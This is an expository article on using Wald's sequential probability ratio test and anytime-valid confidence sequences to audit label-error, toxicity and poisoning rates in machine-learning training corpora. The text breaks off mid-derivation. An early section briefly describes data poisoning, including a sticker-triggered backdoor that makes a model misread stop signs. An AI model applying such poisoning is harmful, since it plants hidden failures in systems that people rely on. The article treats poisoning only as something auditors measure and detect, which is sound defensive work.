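# Sequential hypothesis testing for defect and poisoning rates in training data

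## What counts as a defect in training data, and what can a random sample tell about it?

Sequential hypothesis testing is a branch of statistics in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to take another, instead of fixing the number in advance. The decision follows a stopping rule based on all the data seen so far. An auditor can use such tests on a training corpus, the collection of texts, images or other items from which a machine-learning model learns. These collections often hold millions or billions of items, and a person needs time to check each one properly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reported a check of every label in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, which took seven volunteers about two years. An auditor with less time draws items at random, checks each one, and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. It is difficult to stop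 early and still know how often the verdict will be wrong.

A corpus is a fixed, finite list of N items. Each item either passes or fails a stated check, and an item that fails is a defect. If M items fail, the defect rate is p = M/N. This rate is a fixed property of that one corpus and involves no probability. The inspector is the person, model or procedure that applies the check. We assume for now that the inspector makes no mistakes, though this is rarely true in practice.

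The defect rate depends on the criteria used to check the data. RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach examined, sorts documents from litigation against American tobacco companies into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its makers never published definitions of those categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. By their criteria, 10.5% of the labels are wrong. That figure includes documents that fit two categories equally well. It falls to 9.0% without them and rises to 11.5% with the documents that the reviewers could not settle.

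### Mistakes, unwanted content and poison

Most measured defects are accidental label errors. One example comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image recognition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". The snake is a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

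Web text usually has no label that could be wrong, but a corpus builder may still want to exclude some of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject neutrally. They count a guide to buying drugs on the dark web as toxic, but they would keep a history of riots because it is topical.

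A poisoned item is one that an adversary plants or alters to change what the trained model does. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with small yellow stickers to a corpus of road scenes and labels them "speed limit". A model trained on that corpus may classify ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassify any with the sticker. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (2020) formally defines the attacker's aim as building a poison dataset such that the model trained on it gives a chosen target input a wrong label. Unlike a careless annotator, an attacker chooses where the poisoned items go and what they look like, and may need very few of them.

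### Measured rates

The best-known estimate of label error is an average of 3.3% across ten widely used datasets, from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). An algorithm first flagged items whose label disagreed with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, which counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. For ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 as errors, or 5.8% of the total. The ten rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches. All of them are roughly lower bounds, because nobody checked the items that the algorithm didn't flag.

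Newer counts are higher. In a study by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with suggestions from several models, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, twice the 2021 figure. They also checked images that had not been flagged and revised the definitions of many classes, so part of the increase comes from a more thorough search and part from the new definitions. ImageNet's validation images are used for testing, but a full count also exists for the training data of RVL-CDIP, where 10.45% of the labels in the training split of 320,000 documents are wrong. Across the whole RVL-CDIP collection, the rate varies by category from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which are actually memos.

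Mendu and colleagues looked for unwanted content in random samples of a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections built from it. Using a written prompt, GPT-4o classified 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, along with 2.1% of those in C4 and 3.9% of those in FineWeb. The sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points. GPT-4o's classification errors are a much larger source of doubt. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, it found 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it classified as toxic really were.

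The widest range of rates comes from Chinese text. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites and garbled phrases in 11 open corpora. Pollution ranged from 0.50% in WuDao, a curated corpus, to 83.38% in the Chinese part of OSCAR, which is close to raw web text. These are shares of tokens (the short strings into which a tokenizer cuts text), not documents, and only tokens with at least three Chinese characters count. A fine-tuned language model classified the tokens with the help of web searches. It needed the searches because words that are harmless separately can mean something else together. For example, the words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together name a gambling brand.

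### From a sample to a verdict

In simple random sampling, the auditor draws n of the N items in such a way that every set of n is equally likely. The number X of defects in the sample then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

On average X/n equals p, and its standard deviation is at most √(p(1−p)/n). The size of the corpus hardly affects the standard deviation. If one item in ten is defective, a random sample of 1,000 estimates the rate to within about 1.9 percentage points 95 times in 100, whether the corpus holds 400,000 items or four billion.

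This works only if the items are chosen at random. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that models find difficult, many of them taken from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) matched 5,464 of its images to the new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label. The definition of an error is slightly different there, but the rate is higher than 12% mostly because the images were selected for difficulty, and a wrong label is one reason a model "fails" on an image. Someone who inspected only hard images would greatly overestimate ImageNet's error rate.

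Random sampling also does not remove inspection errors. Before the full count of RVL-CDIP, Larson and colleagues had estimated its error rate at 8.1% from a random sample of 16,000 training documents, 1,000 per category. The full count of the training split, again excluding documents that fit two categories, gave 8.97%. Sampling error explains about 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gap. Larson and Leach suspect that people who review a whole category notice patterns that people who review a sample miss.

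Often the auditor needs to decide whether to use the corpus or send it back, more than to estimate its defect rate. The auditor chooses an acceptable defect rate p0 and a higher, unacceptable rate p1. The probability of a false alarm, which is rejecting a corpus whose rate is acceptable, should be at most alpha, and the probability of a missed detection, which is accepting a corpus whose rate is unacceptable, should be at most beta. Factories have long used such rules, known as acceptance sampling, and *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies them to annotated datasets. The simplest plan consists of a sample size and the largest number of defects the auditor will tolerate in the sample.

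Suppose an auditor sets an acceptable defect rate of 10% and an unacceptable rate of 20% for a large corpus, checks 100 randomly chosen items, and rejects the corpus if 16 or more are defective. A corpus with a defect rate of exactly 10% has a 4.0% chance of being rejected, and one at 20% has a 13% chance of passing. A corpus at 15% passes a little more than half the time. The plan gives no guarantee between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so the auditor must be willing to accept either verdict there.

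### Why looking early is dangerous

Checking 100 items is tedious, and an auditor who finds seven defects in the first 20 will want to stop. Suppose the auditor looks at the results after every 20 items, each time using a threshold suited to a sample of that size, so that each look has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table gives the exact probabilities for a large corpus with a defect rate of 10%, which should pass.

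| Items checked | Reject at this many defects | False alarm if this were the only look | False alarm at this look or an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 11 | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| 80 | 14 | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 10.0% |

The false alarm rate has risen from 4.0% to 10.0%, although each threshold was correct on its own. As the second row shows, the corpus fails at the first look in 4.3% of audits, and in a further 2.4% it passes the first look but fails at the second. These false alarms add up. Many of the corpora that fail at 20 items would have passed at item 100, since a bad run gets diluted as more items come in, but the auditor has already stopped sampling. More looks raise the rate further, and if the auditor could go on sampling forever with thresholds of this sort, the probability of a false alarm would climb towards 100%.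 Similarly, stopping early on a lucky run of clean items raises the rate of missed detections.

So an auditor who wants to stop early needs thresholds that account for all the looks at the data together. Sequential analysis began with this problem during the Second World War, when Abraham Wald and others at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group wanted a cheaper way to inspect military supplies than acceptance-sampling plans with a fixed number of items. The American authorities thought the method useful enough to restrict its circulation. Wald published it in 1945.

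Sequential testing has only recently been applied to training data, and in few papers. Klie and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to study acceptance sampling for annotation, and they describe three kinds of plan, one of which is sequential. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audit labels with confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true rate with a stated probability, so the auditor can stop at any point. Both papers are about wrong labels. No sequential test for the share of poisoned items in a training corpus seems to have been published, so claims about such tests have to rest on general theorems and calculation.

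### Where the randomness comes from

The corpus is fixed, so the randomness behind the 4% false alarm rate in the examples above comes from the auditor's draw. Of all the samples the auditor's random numbers could have picked, 4% would raise a false alarm. This rate doesn't depend on how the defects arose or where they are in the corpus. Lin and colleagues prove their guarantee in this form, for every possible set of true labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets the same requirement for audits of a fixed corpus: the auditor chooses the procedure without regard to the labels, and from then on a random seed and the labels revealed so far determine every step.

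Much of statistics instead treats the data as random, with items drawn independently from one distribution and each defective with the same probability regardless of earlier items. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) bases a test for poisoning on a weaker assumption, exchangeability, under which every ordering of a dataset is equally probable. Such assumptions let the auditor draw conclusions about data not yet collected, which random sampling from N existing items does not allow. But the auditor cannot ensure that they hold, and an adversary has a strong incentive to violate them.

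Suppose a corpus has 1,000 items, and one careless annotator got the first 100 wrong while the rest are fine. The true defect rate is 10%. If the items were independent draws, the first 100 would be as good a sample as any other. An auditor who assumes this and checks the first 100 will find a defect rate of 100%, whereas a random sample of 100 items will contain about ten defects.

To draw a random sample, the auditor needs a list of all the items, access to any of them, and random numbers that the supplier can't predict. Zhang and colleagues instead read a continuous stretch from the start of each corpus, because in their trial on Common Crawl text a random sample took 22 times as long to collect. The two samples were about equally accurate in that trial, but this is little evidence that they would be for a corpus whose builder sorted it by source.

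With a large corpus and a properly random sample, both views lead to nearly the same calculation, because removing 100 items from a million barely changes the chance that the next one is defective. The calculations differ when the auditor takes items in order of arrival or draws whole batches of related items at once. In those cases, whether the stated error rates still hold when defects are clustered, or when an adversary placed them, depends largely on which kind of randomness the test relied on.

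## How does Wald's test decide whether a defect rate is acceptable?

In the earlier example, checking the results five times instead of once raised the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 10.0%. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule called the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) that lets the auditor check the results after every item. Zhang, Mei and Cummings (2022), in *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians*, trace the SPRT to tests of anti-aircraft gunnery. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described its purpose as choosing between two actions at risks the investigator can set.

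Suppose an auditor wants to accept a corpus if 1% of its labels are wrong (the acceptable rate p0) and reject it if 3% are wrong (the unacceptable rate p1). The auditor tolerates a false alarm probability alpha of 5% and a missed detection probability beta of 10%. The corpus is large and the auditor draws items at random, so the draws are nearly independent.

### The running score

After each check, the auditor compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. If n items have turned up d defects, the likelihood ratio is

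$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-d}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results at a defect rate of 3%, divided by their probability at a rate of 1%. It starts at 1. A defect is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so each defect triples the ratio. A clean item is slightly less probable at 3%, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The order of the defects doesn't affect the ratio.

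Sums are easier to handle than products, so auditors usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. Each defect adds ln 3 ≈ 1.099 to this score and each clean item subtracts 0.0204, so about 54 clean items cancel one defect.

Wald set an upper threshold A and a lower threshold B for the ratio:

$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, A is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and B is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Their logarithms are 2.890 and −2.251. After every item, the auditor does one of three things:

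- reject the corpus if the score is 2.890 or more;
- accept it if the score is −2.251 or less;
- otherwise check another item.

If every item is clean, the score reaches the lower limit at item 111 and the auditor accepts. If items 40 and 95 are defective, the score is 0.30 after each one, because the 54 clean items between them lower the score by as much as the second defect raises it. If no more defects turn up, the auditor accepts at item 220. The auditor can reject a bad corpus much sooner, since three defects among the first 22 items are enough for rejection.

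### The chart

Inspectors with pencil and paper don't need to calculate any logarithms. Lewis (1992), in *An examination of the performance of a natural truncation point*, describes the chart that Wald devised for them, with the number of items checked on the horizontal axis and the number of defects found on the vertical axis. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to each threshold and solving for d gives two parallel straight lines:

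$$d=-h_0+sn\quad\text{(accept on or below)}\qquad d=h_1+sn\quad\text{(reject on or above)}$$

With k = ln(p1/p0) + ln((1−p0)/(1−p1)), which is 1.119 here, the constants are

$$h_0=\frac{-\ln B}{k}=2.012\qquad h_1=\frac{\ln A}{k}=2.583\qquad s=\frac{\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{k}=0.01824$$

The inspector plots a point after each item and continues while the points stay between the lines. Because defects are counted in whole numbers, a short table can replace the chart.

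| Defects found | Accept once this many items are checked | Reject if found within this many items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | – |
| 1 | 166 | – |
| 2 | 220 | – |
| 3 | 275 | 22 |
| 4 | 330 | 77 |
| 5 | 385 | 132 |
| 6 | 440 | 187 |

Each additional defect postpones acceptance by about 55 items. The slope s corresponds to a defect rate of 1.82%. If defects occur at exactly that rate, the plotted path runs parallel to the lines on average and crosses one only by chance.

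### Why the error rates hold

Suppose the true rate is 1%. The next check triples the likelihood ratio with probability 0.01 and multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 with probability 0.99. On average, the ratio is multiplied by

$$0.01\times3+0.99\times\frac{0.97}{0.99}=0.03+0.97=1$$

So the ratio is not expected to grow or shrink, whatever has happened so far. A non-negative running score that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale. It is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games.

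By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler's fortune ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c, for any c above 1. To see why, suppose the gambler stops when the fortune reaches c, or after n games if it hasn't. The average final fortune is one dollar, because the games are fair. This average is also at least c times the probability of having reached c, because the fortune is never negative. That probability is therefore at most 1/c. This holds for every n, so it holds however long the gambler plays.

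A false alarm requires the likelihood ratio to reach A when the true rate is 1%, so its probability is at most 1/A. The same argument applies to missed detections, using the reciprocal of the ratio. If the true rate is 3%, the reciprocal is a test martingale, since 0.03 × 1/3 + 0.97 × 0.99/0.97 = 1. Acceptance requires the reciprocal to reach 1/B, so the probability of a missed detection is at most B.

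These bounds also hold for corpora with defect rates below 1% or above 3%. If the true rate is below 1%, the average multiplier is less than 1, so the gambler loses on average and high fortunes are even rarer. The false-alarm argument requires only that the conditional defect rate (the probability that the next item is defective, given all earlier items) never exceeds 1%. The bounds also hold if the auditor checks the score only every 20 items, because they cover the score after every item.

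### Wald's thresholds are approximate

With A = 18 and B = 0.105, the guaranteed limits are 5.6% for false alarms and 10.5% for missed detections. Both are a little worse than what the auditor asked for. Wald's formulas come from a sharper relation, which the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove in a few lines. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable at p1 as at p0. Adding up all such sequences shows that the probability of rejection at p1 is at least A times the probability of rejection at p0. Writing α′ and β′ for the true error probabilities, and treating acceptance in the same way,

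$$\alpha'\le\frac{1-\beta'}{A}\qquad \beta'\le B(1-\alpha')$$

The ratio usually jumps past a threshold rather than landing exactly on it, which statisticians call overshoot. Without overshoot, both relations would be equalities, and Wald's A and B would give error rates of exactly alpha and beta. In the example, one defect can raise the ratio from just under 18 to almost 54. Overshoot at the lower threshold is at most about 2%, because a clean item changes the ratio only slightly.

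Adding up the probabilities of all the paths on the chart gives the true error rates. The probability of a false alarm is just under 3.5%, well below the 5% allowed, and the probability of a missed detection is about 10.05%, slightly above the 10% allowed. The excess is harmless here, but it shows that Wald's thresholds don't strictly guarantee both targets. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the thresholds guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to no more than alpha plus beta. Two packages for the statistical language R nevertheless use these thresholds.

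An auditor who needs a strict guarantee can use A = 1/alpha and B = beta instead. In the example these are 20 and 0.10, and acceptance without any defect then takes 113 items instead of 111. Fischer and Ramdas also found a way to reduce the waste from overshoot. Any excess above the rejection threshold is useless, so they cap the ratio there. Capping makes the average multiplier less than 1 under the acceptable rate, which leaves room to raise the multipliers a little and still satisfy Ville's inequality. In simulations with normally distributed data, when the test stopped only for rejection, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations. The saving was small in their example with yes-or-no data, which tested a share of 50% against 55%, because each observation there changes the ratio only slightly, much less than a defect does when defects are rare.

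### How many items the test takes

The number of items varies from one audit to the next, but its average is easy to approximate. *Sequential hypothesis testing in online controlled experiments* (Pérez Reverte, 2024) derives the approximation from Wald's identity, by which the average final score equals the average number of items multiplied by the average change in score per item.

At a true rate of 1%, the score changes by an average of 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.00922 per item. If we ignore overshoot, the final score is −2.251 in 95% of audits and 2.890 in the other 5%, which averages −1.994. Dividing this by the average change per item gives an average audit length of 216 items. At a true rate of 3%, the average change is 0.01316 and the average final score is 2.376, so the audit takes 181 items on average.

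These figures are too low because the score overshoots the boundary and so moves further than the formula assumes. The full calculation gives averages of about 225 items at 1% and 208 at 3%. The usual normal approximation gives 365 items for a fixed sample that meets the same targets, but exact binomial probabilities give a minimum of 390, with the auditor rejecting the corpus if the sample contains eight or more defects. Compared with that 390-item sample, the SPRT checks on average 42% fewer items at 1% and 47% fewer at 3%.

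The saving is larger for very clean corpora. If there are no defects, the SPRT takes 111 items, 72% fewer than the fixed sample. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard for factory inspection, gives 85% as the largest possible saving for very good lots.

Wald's test saves samples by stopping early on easy cases and collecting more data on hard ones. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives an example with a single item, where a buyer must decide which of two labels is right by asking crowd workers who are each correct 75% of the time. If the buyer always asks 20 workers and goes with the majority, the answer is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the buyer instead stops when one label is about ten votes ahead, which also takes 20 workers on average, the error rate is 0.0017%.

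The number of items the test needs depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. The average change in score per item measures how much evidence one check provides, and it shrinks quickly as p0 and p1 get closer. A reliability guide by RAC, a US Defense Department centre, suggests testing incoming material at 10% defective against 20%. With alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 items at either rate, compared with about 100 for a fixed sample. Telling 1% from 3% takes about four times as many items, even though the higher rate is three times the lower one instead of twice, because defects are much rarer.

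### Corpora between the two rates

The auditor has set targets only at 1% and 3%, but the true rate can be anything. The operating characteristic is the probability of acceptance as a function of the true rate. Wald found a way to approximate it at every rate. For each true rate p other than s, there is one non-zero number h such that the ratio raised to the power h is a test martingale:

$$p\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^h+(1-p)\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^h=1$$

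It follows, if we again ignore overshoot, that the probability of acceptance is

$$L(p)=\frac{A^h-1}{A^h-B^h}$$

The formula gives 95% at p0, where h is 1, and 10% at p1, where h is −1. At the slope rate s, h is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is h1/(h0 + h1), or 56%. The average number of items at that rate is h0h1/(s(1−s)), or 290.

| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance | Average items checked |
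|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 151 |
| 1.0% | 95% | 216 |
| 1.5% | 76% | 281 |
| 1.82% | 56% | 290 |
| 2.0% | 45% | 282 |
| 3.0% | 10% | 181 |
| 4.0% | 2% | 114 |

All the figures in the table are Wald's approximations. At a defect rate of 1.82%, the full calculation gives a 59% chance of acceptance and an average sample of about 330 items.

As with a fixed sample, the verdict has no guaranteed error rate when the true defect rate is between p0 and p1, and near 2% the two verdicts are about equally likely. The web collection C4, in which GPT-4o classified 2.1% of pages as toxic, could get either one. The auditor can narrow this range by moving p0 and p1 closer together, but would then have to check many more items.

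The test also takes longest when the true defect rate is one at which the verdict matters least. If an auditor would accept either verdict at 2%, for example, they will check more items on average at 2% than at 1% or 3%. ISO warns that the plotted path may stay between the lines for a long time when the true rate is close to the lines' slope.

### Setting a limit

Every audit with an SPRT ends eventually. Pérez Reverte proves that the probability of still being undecided after n items falls at least as fast as a geometric series. In the example, at a true rate of 1%, every 55 additional items settle, in the long run, about 30% of the audits that are still open. But an audit's length has no upper limit, and long audits are not especially rare. After 385 items, when a fixed sample would be nearly finished, 10% of audits are still undecided at a true rate of 1%, 12% at 3% and 28% at 1.82%.

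An auditor with a budget therefore needs to truncate the test by setting a maximum number of items and a rule for what to do on reaching it. Wald warned that truncation changes the error rates. Lewis, in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examined Jürgen Petersen's proposal for choosing the limit. If the true rate is p0, the probability of having accepted the corpus rises with every acceptance point on the chart. Petersen's limit is the first point at which this probability exceeds 1 − alpha. An auditor who reaches that point without a decision rejects the corpus.

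For a test of a 1% defect rate against 3%, the limit is 714 items. If the true rate is 1%, the auditor accepts the corpus within that limit in just over 95% of audits, so the false alarm rate stays below 5% even if all the others end in rejection. Stopping at the limit can't make missed detections more frequent, because it only turns undecided audits into rejections. At a true rate of 1.82%, about 8% of audits reach the limit.

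Lewis simulated 26 plans with different pairs of rates, using 5,000 lots of 5,000 items for each true rate. The operating characteristics of the truncated tests did not differ significantly from Wald's theoretical ones, and truncation hardly reduced the average number of items inspected. Lewis also tried a more lenient rule, which accepts a lot that reaches the limit if its defect count is within one of the acceptance line. This raised the missed detection rate to about 11%, and to 12.8% in the worst plan.

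The auditor should fix the limit and the rule before starting. ISO forbids switching between a fixed and a sequential plan during an inspection, because a choice that depends on the results so far can change the error rates drastically. ISO also lists practical reasons to prefer a fixed sample. Nobody knows in advance how long a sequential inspection will take, so the work is hard to schedule. If each check takes a long time but many can run at once, a fixed sample finishes sooner. Both points apply to human annotators, who often work in parallel.

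### In what sense the test is the best possible

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test, fixed-sample or sequential, with error probabilities as low as those of the SPRT needs fewer observations on average, either when the rate is p0 or when it is p1. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong. It means that a test with error probabilities that low can't improve on the SPRT's average for good corpora even by inspecting more items from bad ones.

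The theorem applies only when the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. It covers only competing tests whose error probabilities are no higher than the SPRT's actual ones, which may differ from the ones the auditor asked for. With Wald's thresholds, the test in the example is the best among those with false alarm rates up to 3.5%. The auditor was willing to accept 5%, so a test with a lower rejection threshold could meet the targets with fewer items.

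The theorem also applies only at the two chosen rates, and other tests can do better between them. In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed the problem of finding the test that minimizes the average number of items checked at whichever true rate makes that average largest. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, solve it numerically for yes-or-no data. They choose a rate between p0 and p1, set a maximum number of items, and assign a penalty to each kind of error. Working backwards from the maximum, they compare the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from checking one more item. They then adjust the chosen rate until the resulting test takes longest, on average, at that rate. This worked in every case they tried, although they doubt that anyone will prove that it always does. An auditor who expects many borderline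 corpora may prefer such a test, which also limits how many items need checking.

Draws without replacement are not independent. The effect is negligible in a large corpus, but in a corpus of 1,000 items with ten defects, 300 clean draws raise the defect rate of the remainder from 1% to 1.43%. Fischer and Ramdas describe a test, developed for checking election results, that allows for this. Before each draw, the auditor calculates the conditional defect rate for a corpus exactly at p0, which is (Np0 − d)/(N − n). The score then changes according to how the next result compares with that rate, so it remains a test martingale for a corpus at p0 and Ville's inequality still applies. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, which covers the classical plans, assumes that defects occur independently and allows the plans to be used on an isolated lot only if it is large and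 the expected defect rate is well below 10%. A training corpus is usually an isolated lot. Random draws from a large corpus meet the independence assumption closely enough, but drawing correlated items together can violate it.

### A verdict is not an estimate

A rejection shows that the results were at least 18 times as probable at a defect rate of 3% as at 1%. It does not show that the rate is 3% or more, since the true rate may be neither, and the test rejects a corpus at 2% more than half the time. The share of rejected corpora that are in fact acceptable can also differ from the 5% false alarm rate, because it depends on how many good and bad corpora the auditor receives. If nearly all of them are good, most rejections may be false alarms.

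The share of defects in the sample is also a poor guide to the true rate, because the auditor stopped when the evidence looked extreme. An auditor who rejects a corpus after three defects in 22 items has seen a defect rate of 13.6%, but a corpus with a true rate of 3% produces at least three defects in its first 22 items 2.7% of the time. An auditor who accepts after 111 clean items has seen a rate of zero, but this happens in 33% of audits when the true rate is 1% and in 3.4% when it is 3%. To say which rates are compatible with the results, the auditor needs an interval that stays valid when the stopping point depends on the data.

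## How can a defect rate be estimated when checking may stop at any time?

After an SPRT, the obvious estimate of the defect rate is the number of defects found divided by the number of items checked. In a random sample of fixed size, this share is right on average. When the results decide the sample size, it is biased. Suppose an auditor checks items until the first defect turns up, at item n, and reports a share of 1/n. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the average of that share when the true rate is p:

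$$\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

When the true defect rate is 1%, the observed share of defects averages 4.7% across audits. One audit in a hundred ends at the first item with a share of 100%, and those audits alone contribute one percentage point to the average.

With an SPRT the bias can go either way. In the test of 1% against 3%, with a true rate of 1%, the share at the moment of stopping averages about 0.8%. Rejected corpora show 4.7% on average and accepted ones about 0.6%. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) derives the same pattern for a rule that stops at an upper boundary or, failing that, at a time limit: the share is too high on average after a crossing and too low without one. Shin and colleagues also have a formula for the overall bias, where T is the number of items checked:

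$$E[\text{share}]-p=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{share},\,T)}{E[T]}$$

If longer audits tend to have a higher share of defective items, the average share across audits is lower than the true defect rate p. That happens here because the most common audit stops after 111 clean items, so it is short and has a share of zero. The average number of defects found still equals p times the average number of items checked. A buyer who pools many audits of corpora with the same defect rate can therefore estimate that rate by dividing total defects by total items checked, but this doesn't help with a single corpus.

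### Why an ordinary interval loses its coverage

An ordinary confidence interval has the same weakness. It relies on how far the sample share typically falls from the true rate. *Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* points out that optional stopping changes both the mean and the variance of that distance.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from exact binomial probabilities, contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor instead computes it when the SPRT of 1% against 3% stops, and the true rate is 3.32%, the interval contains the true rate in only about 91% of audits. It misses the true rate for every accepted corpus, where it ends just below 3.32%, and for the quickest rejections, where it starts above 3.32%.

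This loss is moderate because the SPRT's stopping rule doesn't depend on the interval. The loss is far larger when an auditor watches the interval and stops once it excludes some unwelcome rate. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated ordinary 95% intervals for 40 quantities at once. With a single look at the end, at least one interval missed its true value in 18.9% of simulations, because there were 40 chances to miss. With 20 looks, this rose to 76.2%. According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), the chance that an ordinary interval has missed at least once grows towards 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

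Statisticians have long known how to correct an interval for one particular stopping rule, but the auditor must then keep to that rule. A confidence sequence works for all of them. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, …, one after each check, such that

$$P(p\in C_n\ \text{for every } n)\ge 1-\alpha$$

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has 1 − alpha coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance. In a confidence sequence, all the intervals contain the true rate simultaneously with probability 1 − alpha, so the interval at which the auditor stops is right at least that often, whatever the reason for stopping. This kind of guarantee is called anytime-valid.

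The two kinds of coverage can differ greatly. Lin and colleagues also tried Bayesian intervals with no anytime guarantee, for a biodiversity score computed from corrected labels. In 96 of 100 simulated audits, the interval contained the true score when the audit stopped. It had contained the score throughout the audit in only 53 or 71 of them, depending on how the items were drawn. An auditor using a different stopping rule from the one in the experiment could therefore have stopped when the interval missed the true score.

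### A bet against every candidate rate

An auditor can build a confidence sequence from the test martingales behind Wald's test. The auditor runs one martingale against each candidate rate m from 0 to 100% and keeps the candidates not yet rejected. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes each martingale as the capital of a gambler who bets that m is wrong.

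The gambler starts with one dollar. Before each check, the gambler puts a share b of the current capital on "defective" and the rest on "clean". If m were the true rate, fair odds would pay 1/m dollars for each dollar on "defective" and 1/(1−m) for each dollar on "clean". The capital is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{b}{m}\ \text{ after a defect}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1-b}{1-m}\ \text{ after a clean item}$$

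If the true rate is m, the average multiplier is b + (1 − b) = 1, so the capital is a test martingale. The gambler profits from defects when b is above m and from clean items when b is below m. When b = m, the capital never changes. Ryu and Wornell (2024) call this a race between two horses in *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors*. Wald's likelihood ratio is the special case in which the gambler plays against m = p0 and always bets b = p1.

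For a 95% confidence sequence, the auditor rejects a candidate when the capital against it reaches 1/0.05 = 20 dollars. By Ville's inequality, the capital against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Only rejecting the true rate would be a mistake, so the auditor can play infinitely many games at once without correcting for multiple tests. A rejected candidate can stay rejected even if the capital against it later falls.

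The gambler may change b after every item, using everything seen so far, but must fix it before seeing the next item. Someone who saw the item first could bet everything on the right outcome every time and would soon reject even the true rate. Knowing only part of the item in advance also breaks the game's guarantee. In RVL-CDIP, for example, wrong labels are far more common among letters than among résumés, so an auditor who raises the stake on "defective" after seeing the label "letter" has better odds than the game assumes.

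Any stakes within these rules give a valid confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for this hypothesis is the capital from some series of bets, so only the stakes are left to choose.

### 500 clean items

Suppose an auditor has checked 500 random items from a very large corpus and found no defects. How high could the defect rate still be?

If the auditor had fixed the sample size at 500, the 95% upper bound would be the defect rate m at which the chance that all 500 items are clean is 5%. Solving (1 − m)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives m = 0.60%.

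An auditor who wants to be free to stop at any time has to choose stakes. With no idea of the true rate, it seems natural to spread the bets evenly over all alternatives. This means averaging the likelihood ratio uniformly over every alternative rate b, which gives a capital of

$$K_n(m)=\frac{\int_0^1 b^{d}(1-b)^{n-d}\,db}{m^{d}(1-m)^{n-d}}$$

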